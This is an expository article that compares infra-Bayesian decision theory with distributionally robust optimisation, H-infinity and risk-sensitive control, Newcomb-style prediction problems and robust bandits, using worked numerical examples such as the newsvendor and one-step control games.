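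A divergence ball can give a guarantee without containing the true distribution. If demand can take any value in a range, a relative-entropy ball around finitely many observations excludes P₀ at every radius. Henry Lam and others nevertheless proved that certain divergence balls with a radius proportional to 1/N give confidence intervals for the best achievable expected loss, with coverage that approaches the intended level as N grows. An infra-Bayesian agent's lower bounds, however, depend on the true environment being in its set.

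### What more data will not settle

All these radii shrink to zero because a single fixed distribution generates the data. Some results cover dependent data, such as data from a Markov process, but they still assume a stable process that the agent can estimate.

The infra-Bayesian hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" makes no such assumption about the odd-numbered bits. They might all be 0 for the first million observations and 1 from then on. After those million observations, a ball around the observed frequencies would be tiny and would not contain the distribution of the later bits. In Appel and Kosoy's repeated decisions, where nature chooses again in every round, data can be evidence against a whole model but don't narrow nature's choice within it.

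Scarf's moment set works well in this setting. Suppose the demand distribution can change arbitrarily from day to day, but always has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 given the past. An order of 115 still has an expected profit of at least 360 each day. This guarantee is possible because the set does not shrink, though that is a drawback if demand is stable.

One ball can cover both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose past demand came from P₀, but tomorrow's distribution may be anywhere within a Wasserstein distance s of P₀. If a ball of radius r_N around the data contains P₀, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius r_N + s contains tomorrow's distribution. As data accumulate, r_N goes to zero but s stays the same. With the order of 120, a drift of s = 2 would permanently reduce the newsvendor's guarantee by 10 a day. In infra-Bayesian terms, each possible P₀ gives one hypothesis,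 which is the ball of radius s around it. Data can help the agent find the centre, but s has to come from some other knowledge of how much demand can change.

DRO usually uses one set of distributions for all decisions, unlike Appel and Kosoy's models. But Rahimian and Mehrotra's earlier survey, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), describes work in which the set depends on the decision. A newsvendor who can advertise would need such a set, because advertising can change demand.

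### Worst cases over utility functions

Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023) moves the ambiguity from the world to the agent's goals. Appel starts from the fact that, under a single utility function, a random choice is optimal only if every option it might select is optimal. An agent designed to choose at random among fairly good plans would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself to always take the best one.

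An *infrafunction* is a closed convex set of utility functions that also contains every continuous function at least as high as one of its members. Its value at a distribution μ over the agent's options is the lowest expected utility of μ under any function in the set. Appel proves that if the options form a compact metric space, infrafunctions correspond one to one with the concave, upper semicontinuous functions of μ. This mirrors the duality theorem for infradistributions, with probabilities and utilities swapped.

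The main application has the same form as a DRO problem. The agent sees a utility function f, but the true one, g, may differ. It has a reference distribution ν over options, such as the choices a person would make, and knows only that (E_ν[|f − g|^p])^(1/p) ≤ ε for some p ≥ 1. The worst expected utility of μ is then

$$E_\mu[f] - \varepsilon \left\| \frac{d\mu}{d\nu} \right\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

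As with the Wasserstein ball, the worst case is the apparent value minus the radius times a measure of how exposed the decision is. For p = 1, that measure is the largest factor by which μ raises the probability of any option above its probability under ν. Suppose a person's options have apparent utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the radius ε is 0.02. Choosing at random from the top fraction k then has a worst-case expected utility of 1 − k/2 − 0.02/k. The best k is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8. Choosing from the top 2% could give −0.01, because all the error might be concentrated there.

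Choosing at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution is called *quantilisation*. It resembles conditional value at risk, except that the agent picks the best cases instead of nature picking the worst. Jessica Taylor and Kosoy had already derived quantilisation from the case p = 1. Appel's new result covers the range from p = 1 to p = ∞. At p = ∞, the agent simply maximises f over the options that ν allows. For p = 2, the penalty equals ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the Pearson divergence of μ from ν. DRO limits nature with the same divergence that restrains the agent here.

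Appel did not know what uncertainty about utility would lead to *softmax*, which chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(f/τ) for some constant τ. A commenter on the post pointed to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as another case in which worst-case reasoning leads to randomisation. For finitely many options, we can derive an answer from Donsker and Varadhan's formula for relative entropy, a standard tool in DRO. Suppose the agent knows only that

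$$E_\nu\big[e^{(f-g)/\tau}\big] \le 1$$

The formula implies that the worst-case expected utility of μ is E_μ[f] − τR(μ‖ν). The best μ gives each option a probability proportional to ν e^(f/τ), which is softmax if ν is uniform. This agent believes that f does not overstate the true utility on average under ν, and that large overstatements are exponentially rare.

Appel also gives a rule for updating infrafunctions that leaves the agent no incentive to replace its updated goals. Like the update of an infradistribution, the rule adds constants for what the agent's plan achieves in branches that the observation has ruled out, but it adds them to the utility functions in the set.

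Another commenter objected that most of the difficulty lies in justifying the bound ε. If ν includes plans that build a new, unrestricted optimiser, those plans may fill the top of the ranking, and the bound is then unlikely to hold. In DRO, repeated observations of Z can justify the radius, but an agent that never observes its true utility has no such data. Testing the reference behaviour often enough to estimate its value would also mean running its most dangerous actions.

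## What does robust control share with infra-Bayesianism?

Control engineers also have to rely on a model they can't fully trust, but the controllers they design act repeatedly. A *feedback controller* measures a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, compares the measurement with a target, and applies a correction, often many times a second. Engineers design it from a mathematical model of the system, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Feedback compensates for many of these errors because the controller reacts to what the system actually does, but it can also amplify them. If a motor responds much more strongly than the model predicts, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the system becomes *unstable*.

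### Optimal but fragile

By the 1960s engineers could calculate the best controller for a linear system with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. If such a controller can measure every variable exactly, it has a comfortable safety margin. With a single input, it keeps the system stable as long as its corrections have more than half the effect the model predicts.

John Doyle showed in 1978 that this margin can vanish when the controller has to estimate the variables from noisy measurements. His example has two variables, one input and one measurement. Let m be the true strength of the input divided by its strength in the model. The system can be stable only if

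$$1 + (1-m)\,d f > 0$$

where d grows with the noise and f with the weight that the designer puts on staying near the target. If Doyle's noise and weight parameters are both 60, d and f are both 10, and the optimal controller fails if the input is more than 1% stronger than the model says. Higher settings make the margin as small as we like. The controller is the best one for its model, but the criterion that selects it takes no account of any other model.

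### Charging the disturbance for its energy

In 1981 George Zames proposed choosing controllers by their worst-case response to disturbances, an approach that became known as *H-infinity control*. Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published a practical way to calculate such controllers in 1989, and Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard later wrote a book that treats the problem as a game. *Competitive Control* (2021) describes the aim as minimising the worst-case ratio of the controller's cost to the disturbance's energy, which is the sum of the squared disturbances.

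A single step shows how the game works. The system is at x, the target is 0, and the controller applies a correction u. An opponent then adds a disturbance w, so the system moves to x′ = x + u + w. The controller wants to minimise x′² + u², and the opponent wants to maximise it but pays γ² for each unit of energy. The game's payoff is

$$x'^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2$$

1. If γ² is above 1, the opponent's best disturbance is w = (x + u)/(γ² − 1).
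2. Substituting this into x′² − γ²w² gives k(x + u)², where k = γ²/(γ² − 1).
3. The controller therefore minimises k(x + u)² + u², which gives u = −kx/(1 + k).

As γ goes to infinity, k approaches 1 and u approaches −x/2, the best correction when there is no disturbance. At γ² = 2, k is 2 and u is −2x/3. If γ² is below 1, the opponent's gain from a large disturbance exceeds its penalty, so the cost is unbounded whatever the controller does. The table gives the cost x′² + u² when x = 3.

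| Charge γ² | Correction u | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | −3 | 9 | 10 | 18 |

The controller for γ² = 2 guarantees a cost of at most 6 + 2w² for every disturbance w, so the bound rises with the size of w. A maxmin agent with a fixed credal set instead has a single bound, which is guaranteed only if the true distribution is in the set.

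The order of moves matters only when γ², the penalty on the disturbance w, is low. For γ² above 1, the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. A controller that sees w before it acts has a finite guarantee for any γ² above ½, but a controller that acts without seeing w has one only if γ² is at least 1. *Competitive Control* likewise gives separate existence conditions for the two kinds of controller. *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) notes that letting γ go to infinity recovers ordinary optimal control in nonlinear systems too.

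### Many steps

Now suppose the step repeats forever and the costs add up. The lowest charge with a finite guarantee rises from 1 for a single step to about 1.71 for two steps, and approaches 2 as the number of steps grows. At γ² = 2 the robust controller uses u = −x, which cancels the whole deviation at each step. Each disturbance adds to the cost twice, once when it moves the system and once when the controller cancels it. The total cost is therefore at most x₀² + 2(w₁² + w₂² + …), where x₀ is the starting position.

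The ordinary optimal controller for independent random disturbances uses about u = −0.62x. The table compares the two rules by their long-run cost per step.

| Rule | Independent disturbances with mean 0 and variance 1 | A constant disturbance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.62x | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| u = −x | 2 | 2 |

The robust rule has the same loss per unit of energy in both cases, much as Wald's minimax estimator has the same risk for every coin.

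The guarantee also covers errors in the model, because w can stand for the difference between the model's prediction and what happens. Suppose w² is always at most (x² + u²)/4, which covers a motor that delivers 1.5 times the intended correction. Under the rule u = −x, w² is then at most x²/2, so each step at least halves the squared distance from the target. The total cost is at most 3x₀² and the system settles down, whereas Doyle's optimal controller had no such margin for model error.

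### Random disturbances and risk

David Jacobson introduced *risk-sensitive control* in 1973, and Peter Whittle developed it further. The disturbance is random, and the controller minimises θ ln E[exp(C/θ)], where C is the cost. A smaller θ gives high costs more influence. By the entropy formula behind multiplier preferences, this objective equals the highest value of E_p[C] − θR(p‖q) over all distributions p, where q is the assumed distribution of the disturbance.

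In the one-step problem, let q be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Moving its mean to w gives a relative entropy of w²/2, so the penalty is θw²/2. This equals the H-infinity penalty γ²w² if θ = 2γ². Nature also widens the distribution, by an amount that does not depend on u. The risk-sensitive controller with θ = 4 therefore applies the same correction as the H-infinity controller with γ² = 2, although the first faces random noise and the second faces an opponent that picks each disturbance directly. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) also distinguishes an opponent that picks the disturbance from one that picks its distribution.

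### A charge or a limit

Hansen and Sargent's agent doesn't fully trust its approximating model and can face either of two problems. In the *penalty problem*, nature's choice of model incurs the entropy penalty of multiplier preferences, weighted by θ. In the *constraint problem*, nature can choose any model within a fixed entropy limit. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (Hansen and Sargent, 2016) points out that this limit fixes a set of models that does not depend on the agent's plan.

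The one-step game shows when the two problems give the same decision. Suppose w can take any value from −1 to 1 without penalty. If x is at least 1, the worst disturbance is 1 and the best correction is u = −(x + 1)/2. At x = 3 this is −2, the same as with a penalty of 2. At x = 6 the limit gives −3.5 and the penalty gives −4, because the penalized opponent's best choice is then w = 2, which is outside the limit.

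The penalty per unit of energy that matches a limit W is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint, the amount by which the worst-case cost rises per unit of extra energy. Here γ² = (1 + x/W)/2 for x ≥ W, so the multiplier changes with the starting point x. Each problem can reproduce the other's decision from a given start, but no single pair of W and γ² makes them agree from every start. Appel and Kosoy use the same kind of exchange between a limit and a penalty in their theory of learning. One of their measures of how hard a class of models is to learn limits the distance between a model and the agent's current estimate, and they prove that it equals a version that penalises this distance instead, with the best choice of multiplier.

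Over many steps, a penalty on each unit of disturbance energy is easier to use than a limit on total energy. Under the limit, a large disturbance today leaves less energy for later ones, so nature's choices are not rectangular, and the planner has to include the remaining energy in the state. With the penalty, the planner doesn't need to track this and can work backwards from the last step in the usual way.

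Hansen and Sargent's *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* shows that robustness also changes only part of the calculation. It starts from a known shortcut for linear systems with quadratic costs, in which the agent finds the best decision as if it knew the future, then replaces the unknown quantities with forecasts. A robust agent keeps the first step and changes only the forecasts. In the one-step game, the best correction for a known w is −(x + w)/2. At x = 3, an ordinary controller forecasts w = 0 and chooses −1.5, while a robust one with γ² = 2 forecasts w = 1 and chooses −2.

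This robust choice is therefore optimal under a belief that the agent might have held, unlike the safe act g that Levi rejected. As with multiplier preferences, an observer may be unable to detect the robustness. For example, a controller that ignores disturbances but doubles the weight on x′² also chooses −2x/3. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online lecture with code, reproduces a similar equivalence for a household deciding how much to save.

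### How large an error to fear

Nothing so far determines γ or θ. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent use *detection error probabilities* to keep the feared errors plausible. The economist takes the approximating model and the worst-case model that a given θ implies, and calculates how often a statistical test on the available data would pick the wrong one. The detection error probability is the average of the test's error rates under each model. If it is close to ½, the test can hardly distinguish the models, and if it is close to 0, the agent fears an error that it would already have noticed.

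For example, suppose the disturbances are independent and normal with variance 1. The approximating model gives them a mean of 0, and the feared model gives them a mean of 1. The best test checks whether their average is above ½. It is wrong 31% of the time with one observation, about 6% with ten, and almost never with a hundred. An agent with a hundred observations that wants a detection error of at least 10% should fear a mean of at most 0.26. At x = 3 it would choose u = −1.63, close to the ordinary choice of −1.5.

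The 10% figure is a convention, but it is easier to discuss than a value of θ. But this method, like a shrinking ball around the data, assumes that past observations are relevant to future disturbances, so an infra-Bayesian agent can't in general use it to rule out a possibility.

### The control game as an infradistribution

No source seems to set out the correspondence between H-infinity control and infra-Bayesianism, but it follows from the definitions. If utility is the negative of the controller's loss, a disturbance w that carries a penalty of γ²w² for the opponent corresponds to an a-measure with λ = 1, b = γ²w² and a distribution that puts all its probability on w. Together, these a-measures give a C-additive infradistribution, the class that matches variational preferences. If the opponent instead faces a limit on w and no penalty, the result is a sharp infradistribution, which depends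 only on which disturbances are possible. The correspondence requires a cap on the loss, because Kosoy and Appel's definition covers only bounded payoffs.

Control engineers need to penalize the opponent because a quadratic cost has no upper limit, so an unrestricted opponent would make every controller equally bad. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Appel and Kosoy's framework, the opponent can do no worse than reduce them to 0, so a hypothesis can leave part of the world entirely unrestricted.

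In robust control, the engineer usually starts from a complete *nominal* model, allows for deviations from it, and specifies where the disturbance enters. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't need a nominal model. Appel and Kosoy note that most work on learning in robust MDPs assumes that nature's options form a ball around a central model and that the agent trains on that model, for example in a simulator. They drop both assumptions. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict its own movements and those of objects fairly well, but can describe people's behaviour only by a set of distributions.

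*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) also treats other players' inputs as disturbances, with one penalty on the energy of those inputs and another on departures from the policies the player expects. Without the second penalty, the problem is H-infinity control. If the second penalty is large enough to rule out any departure, the player takes the others' policies as given and computes its best response, as in a Nash equilibrium.

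The narrower form of control models makes the worst case easier to compute. In a linear system with quadratic costs, the worst case over all disturbances reduces to matrix equations that engineers can solve even with many variables, but there is no such simplification for a hypothesis of arbitrary form.

### Stability and regret

H-infinity control keeps the total cost within a fixed multiple of the disturbance's energy, starting from the first step. Infra-Bayesian learning theory bounds regret, which is how far the agent's total reward falls short of what a true hypothesis guarantees. Neither guarantee implies the other. An algorithm whose regret grows like √T can make about √T serious mistakes in T rounds, and a single one could destroy an aircraft. A stable controller, meanwhile, can waste resources forever. If the disturbances are independent, the rule u = −x has a cost per step 0.38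 higher than that of the ordinary optimal rule, and it never improves.

Control theorists also study regret, but they usually measure it against a different benchmark. *On the Regret of $\mathcal{H}_{\infty}$ Control* (2022) derives regret bounds for H-infinity controllers. In the one-step game, a controller that plans for a disturbance ŵ costs (w − ŵ)²/2 more than one that knows the actual disturbance w, so a controller that plans for w = 1 has a regret of ½ if there is no disturbance. By Appel and Kosoy's standard, a controller that plays the one-step game optimally has no regret. Regret appears in their theory when the agent doesn't know which game it is in.

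*Adaptive control* addresses that problem by estimating the model while the controller runs, and robust versions allow for the error that remains. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes a related agent in economic terms. It has a prior over several models but fears that none is correct. It values each option by a weighted average of robust-control assessments, one around each model:

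$$\sum_i \mu_i \min_p \big(E_p[u] + \theta R(p \,\|\, q_i)\big)$$

For bounded payoffs, this has the same form as an infra-Bayesian prior over C-additive hypotheses, each of which consists of a model qᵢ and a penalty for departing from it. But the two agents learn differently. Lanzani's agent adjusts both its weights and its concern about misspecification, which falls if a model has explained past observations well. Depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises this concern, the agent ends up behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, a maxmin agent or a robust controller. An infra-Bayesian agent has no separate level of concern, so it becomes less cautious by giving more weight to a more restrictive hypothesis. Lanzani's agent is more vulnerable to a sudden change in a part of the world that has been regular for years, because its caution may have faded by then.

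### Shared ideas, few citations

Infra-Bayesian writers use the word "robust" freely. *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, the post that announced Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, uses it as a synonym for "infra-Bayesian". The paper cites work on robust MDPs, but none of its 27 references concerns H-infinity control, risk-sensitive control or Hansen and Sargent's economics. The related-work section of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* covers robust reinforcement learning and credal sets but not robust control.

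These omissions give no reason to think that infra-Bayesianism descends from the control literature, though some people in the field may have known it. Both fields use zero-sum games, and Hansen and Sargent had connected robust control with Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin agents about two decades before Kosoy and Appel's first posts. Those common sources are enough to explain the similar mathematics.

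## Can the set of possible environments depend on the agent's policy?

Control engineers can let the size of a disturbance depend on the controller's correction, as with the motor whose error grows with the correction. Savage's theory does not allow this, because his agent assigns the states the same probabilities whichever act it considers. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent likewise uses the same set C of priors for every act. This assumption, *act-state independence*, fails if someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction.

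### Newcomb's problem as a table of states

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor first forecasts whether the agent will take one box or two. It then puts 10 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box always holds 1. Finally, the agent takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. (The amounts are those of the simulation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.)

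| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 0 |
| Two boxes | 11 | 1 |

If the two predictions are the states, taking both boxes pays 1 more than taking one in each state. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 higher under every prior, and its lower expectation is 1 higher for every credal set. No credal set can express the predictor's reliability. If the predictor never errs, only the payoffs 10 and 1 can occur, but the calculation also uses 0 and 11. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, but the narrower problem here is how to represent the link between the policy and the prediction.

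One way to restore act-state independence is to choose different states. Let the states be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and suppose the predictor is right with probability α whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then worth 10α and taking both is worth α + 11(1 − α) = 11 − 10α, which are equal at α = 0.55. This works only because the predictor is equally accurate about both choices.

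### Beliefs that take the policy as an input

Kosoy and Appel drop the assumption instead. Their 2020 post *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* defines a *belief function* Θ, which assigns to each policy π a nonempty set Θ(π) of a-measures over the histories that π can produce. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst case over its own set:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Theta(\pi)} \big(\lambda E_\mu[U] + b\big)$$

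where U is the utility of a history. For a perfect predictor, Θ(one box) contains the history in which the agent finds 10, and Θ(two boxes) the history in which it gets 1. The values are 10 and 1.

The name "belief function" is unfortunate because it has another meaning in Dempster–Shafer theory. An infra-Bayesian belief function takes a policy and returns a set, whereas a Dempster–Shafer belief function takes an event and returns a number, the total weight of the evidence that implies the event. In the three-colour urn, for instance, the evidence gives a weight of 1/3 to "red" and 2/3 to "black or yellow", so the belief in black is 0 and the belief in "black or yellow" is 2/3.

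We can turn a belief function back into a maxmin problem with a fixed set, at least when every Θ(π) is a credal set and there are finitely many policies. Let a state list, for each policy, the history that would occur if the agent followed it. Let C be the set of all probability distributions over states under which, for every policy π, the history listed for π has a distribution in Θ(π). Then the lowest expected utility of π over C equals its lowest expected utility over Θ(π). In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there is just one such state, in which the agent gets 10 if it takes one box and 1 if it takes both.

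However, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require the agent to rank *every* function from states to outcomes, including bets on what would have happened under a policy that the agent did not follow. Nobody could settle those bets. The maxmin formula still applies after the change of states, but its justification from observable choices is much weaker.

Kosoy and Appel also prefer belief functions to sets of environments because different sets can have identical consequences. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and sees a red or green light. One environment always shows red and another always shows green. Adding a third, in which the left button gives red and the right button gives green, changes nothing for an agent with deterministic policies, because whichever button it presses, one of the first two environments already produces the same history.

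To qualify as a hypothesis, a map from policies to sets must meet certain conditions. One is continuity, which requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, continuity allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It doesn't allow a predictor that requires this in every future round, because a change in an arbitrarily late round would then empty the box today. The proof that an optimal policy exists relies on continuity.

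Updating has to take the policy into account too. In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads it asks the agent for $100. After tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. In the earlier updating examples, the gain on the branch that did not occur was the same for every option the agent still had. Here that gain depends on whether the agent pays, so the updated belief must be a function of what the agent does next. After heads, and before renormalising, paying is worth −50 + 5,000 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, the same values as before the toss.

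### Rewarding the agent for contradicting a prediction

An ordinary environment's responses depend on what the agent actually does, not on what it would have done in other situations. Diffractor and Vanessa represent a predictor with a set of such environments by using the order of moves in the maxmin rule, where the agent chooses a policy and nature then chooses an environment from the set. Nature's choice can therefore depend on the policy, even though the predictor in the story moves before the agent.

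The *Nirvana trick* puts one environment in the set for each policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, the history ends and the agent gets an enormous reward N. For Newcomb's problem this changes two entries in the table:

| Policy | Environment that expects one box | Environment that expects two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | N | 10 |
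| Two boxes | N | 1 | 1 |

Without the trick, the worst cases were 0 and 1. If N is at least 10, nature does best by choosing the environment with the correct prediction, and the values are 10 and 1, the same values the belief function gave directly. The agent never receives N, whose only purpose is to keep nature from choosing an environment with a false prediction.

The table also shows why randomised policies cause trouble. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin contradicts either prediction half the time, so if N is infinite, its expected reward is infinite in both environments. A finite N can also fail. With N = 11, taking one box with probability 10/11 gives an expected reward of about 10.1 in both environments, slightly more than always taking one box.

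### Predictions that nobody can expose

The trick works only if the agent has a chance to contradict a false prediction. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a driver finds a traveller stranded in a desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him on arrival. Suppose being left in the desert is worth 0, being rescued and paying is worth 9, and being rescued without paying is worth 10. If the driver's predictions are always correct, the policy of paying should be worth 9 and the policy of refusing should be worth 0.

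| Policy | Environment that expects payment | Environment that expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | N | 0 | 0 |

If nature chooses the environment in which the driver predicts refusal, the traveller stays in the desert and can't prove the driver wrong by paying, so both policies are worth 0, however large N is.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* finds the same failure in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would take just that box after seeing it full. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* works through all sixteen combinations of policy and prediction. The policy of always taking both boxes ties with the policy of taking both only when the second is empty, even though a perfect predictor would fill the second box for an agent with the latter policy.

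*Pseudocausality* is the condition that excludes these cases. If Θ(π) contains a distribution over histories, and policy π′ would take the same actions as π in every history to which that distribution gives positive probability, then Θ(π′) must contain the distribution too. A traveller who would refuse to pay is certain to be left in the desert, and one who would pay would act no differently there. Pseudocausality therefore requires the paying traveller's set to include "left in the desert", but the true belief function omits it. Newcomb's original problem and counterfactual mugging meet the condition. In the mugging, an agent that would pay can expose a false prediction whenever the coin lands heads.

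A small chance of error also fixes the hitchhiker problem if N is infinite. Suppose the driver does the opposite of what his prediction recommends 1% of the time. A false prediction of refusal then leads to a rescue with probability 0.01, so paying is worth the smaller of 8.91 and 0.01N, and refusing is worth 0.1. A finite N must be at least 891 for paying to be worth the full 8.91. With N = 10, the best ordinary payoff, the two policies still tie. The required N grows without limit as the driver's error rate approaches zero.

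Kosoy and Appel's other repair is to record which contradictions are possible even when their probability is zero. Nature must then avoid any environment in which the agent might reach N, including one with only an infinitesimal chance of rescue. This gives 9 for paying and 0 for refusing. An agent can also use the belief function Θ directly, since Θ can represent a perfect driver. The failure comes from translating Θ into ordinary environments.

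### Missing probability instead of an infinite reward

An infinite reward that nobody expects to receive is an odd thing to include in a belief. Diffractor later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a natural consequence of the mathematics. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* shows one way to avoid the infinite reward, by using *contributions*. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. If the agent acts against the prediction, the history stops and its probability disappears from the total.

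The post uses losses between 0 and 1 and scores each policy by its highest expected loss over a set of contributions. Missing probability adds no loss, so nature gains nothing from a contradiction. If we define reward as 1 − loss, a contribution with total probability λ is an a-measure with λ + b = 1. The post's sets of contributions are therefore cohomogeneous infradistributions, apart from normalisation. A contradiction now has the best possible payoff instead of an infinite one.

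That amounts to N = 10 for the hitchhiker whose driver errs 1% of the time, which is too little in a single round. Repetition helps, because if nature falsely predicts refusal in each of n rounds, a paying traveller has only a 0.99ⁿ chance of never exposing the false prediction. The traveller's average value is then 10(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 0.1 for one round but 6.3 for a hundred. Over enough rounds, nature does better by predicting correctly almost every time, and the value of paying approaches 8.91 while that of refusing stays at 0.1. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* finds the same dependence on the number of rounds in the noisy version of transparent Newcomb. It also states a general theorem that, under a form of pseudocausality, policies that are optimal in the translated problem are optimal in the original one, in the limit where the agent gives more and more weight to distant rounds.

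### Hidden effort, prices and published predictions

The economist Jacques Drèze had relaxed act-state independence decades earlier, in work that began in 1961. He studied *moral hazard*, in which an agent can influence the state through effort that nobody else observes. Suppose a student can make the probability of passing an exam anything from 0.5 to 0.9. If the student is indifferent to effort, a $100 bet on passing is worth $90 to them, and a $100 bet on failing is worth $50. The two values add up to more than $100, whereas those of Ellsberg's ambiguous bets add up to less. Drèze's agent values a bet at its *highest* expected utility over a set of distributions, because the agent chooses the distribution. Drèze's model has no predictor, and if we treat each level of effort as a policy with a single distribution, it is the infra-Bayesian formula without ambiguity, and therefore without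 a worst case.

Decision-dependent ambiguity sets in distributionally robust optimisation are much closer to infra-Bayesianism. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, Luo and Mehrotra (2018) let the ambiguity set 𝒫(x) vary with the decision x, using moment bounds, Wasserstein balls and several other kinds of set. The decision-maker then minimises the highest expected loss over 𝒫(x). If x is a whole policy, this is the infra-Bayesian rule for a belief function made of credal sets, with losses in place of utilities. The paper appeared two years before Kosoy and Appel's posts.

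A fixed set of environments can mislead Scarf's newsvendor if he also chooses his price. Say mean demand is 130 at a price of 4, 100 at 5 and 70 at 6, always with a standard deviation of 20. The highest expected profits he can guarantee at these prices are about 355, 360 and 305, so he should charge 5. If he assumes that mean demand is 100 at every price, he charges 6, orders 118 papers at a cost of 1 each and believes he has guaranteed an expected profit of 455. But mean demand at that price is 70, so his expected profit cannot exceed 6 × 70 − 118 = 302.

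Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, measure this effect on benchmark problems. For newsvendors with several products, letting the set depend on prices reduced the gap between promised and actual results by up to 65% on average. The larger problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve, because they are generally no longer convex when the set depends on x.

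In these applications, a decision changes demand through something customers can see, such as a price or the location of a shop. A belief function can also depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. 𝒫(x) could too, but its users have had no reason to ask when ordinary environments can reproduce such a set, which is the question pseudocausality answers.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, the study of predictive models that change the data they predict. A bank's credit model, for example, can change how applicants behave. Each model θ produces its own distribution D(θ), so this too is a belief function with one distribution per policy. They distinguish a model that performs best on the data it produces from a *stable* model, which no other model would beat on the data the stable model produces. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect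 predictor and only deterministic choices, taking one box gives the best result, 10, but it is not stable, because taking two boxes would pay 11 if the prediction stayed the same. Only taking two boxes is stable. An agent that repeatedly adjusts its choice to the latest prediction therefore ends up taking two boxes and getting 1. The infra-Bayesian rule re-evaluates the prediction for every policy, so it compares 10 with 1.

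## What changes when the agent must learn the set of probabilities?

The agents in the previous examples knew how nature's options depended on their choices, but a learner has to find this out while collecting rewards. In her thesis, which became a 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Kosoy studied this problem for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options called *arms*, after the levers of slot machines.

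### Three ways to measure regret

In a *robust bandit*, the agent repeatedly chooses among arms, as in the earlier reply to the charge of pessimism. Each arm has a credal set over outcomes. The agent doesn't know these sets but has a class of hypotheses about them. Maximin regret again compares the agent's expected total reward over T rounds with T × V, where V is the reward per round that the true sets guarantee.

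Two older theories use other benchmarks. In a *stochastic bandit*, each arm's reward distribution never changes, and regret compares the agent with the arm that has the highest mean. A stochastic bandit is a robust bandit in which every credal set has one member. In an *adversarial bandit*, rewards can change arbitrarily, and regret compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 1 with a probability that nature can set anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Nature uses 0.9 in half the rounds and 0.3 in the others. The stochastic benchmark does not apply, because B has no fixed mean. The adversarial benchmark is B's average of 0.6 per round. The maximin benchmark is 0.5, which A guarantees.

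The maximin benchmark V is never higher than the average reward of the best arm in hindsight, because the arm that guarantees V would have earned at least V on average in every round. An algorithm with low adversarial regret therefore also has low maximin regret. For k arms, the adversarial algorithm Exp3, published in 2002, has regret of order √(kT) up to logarithmic factors, and it needs no information about credal sets. So a robust bandit with only a few arms, such as the repeated choice among f, g and h, does not require a new algorithm.

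### Many arms, few unknowns

Exp3's bound is useless when there are infinitely many arms, as in Kosoy's example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach through one crossing or to the cinema through another, and cross traffic passes through both. An arm is a choice of how long each light stays red and green, and the reward is minus the total waiting time.

Each hypothesis in this example consists of two numbers, the expected amount of cross traffic and the expected total number of trips to the beach and cinema. Both are constant but unknown. The residents can divide their trips differently every day for any reason, including in response to the lights. In the worst case, they all use the crossing where they wait longer, so the city can get its best guarantee by timing the two crossings alike.

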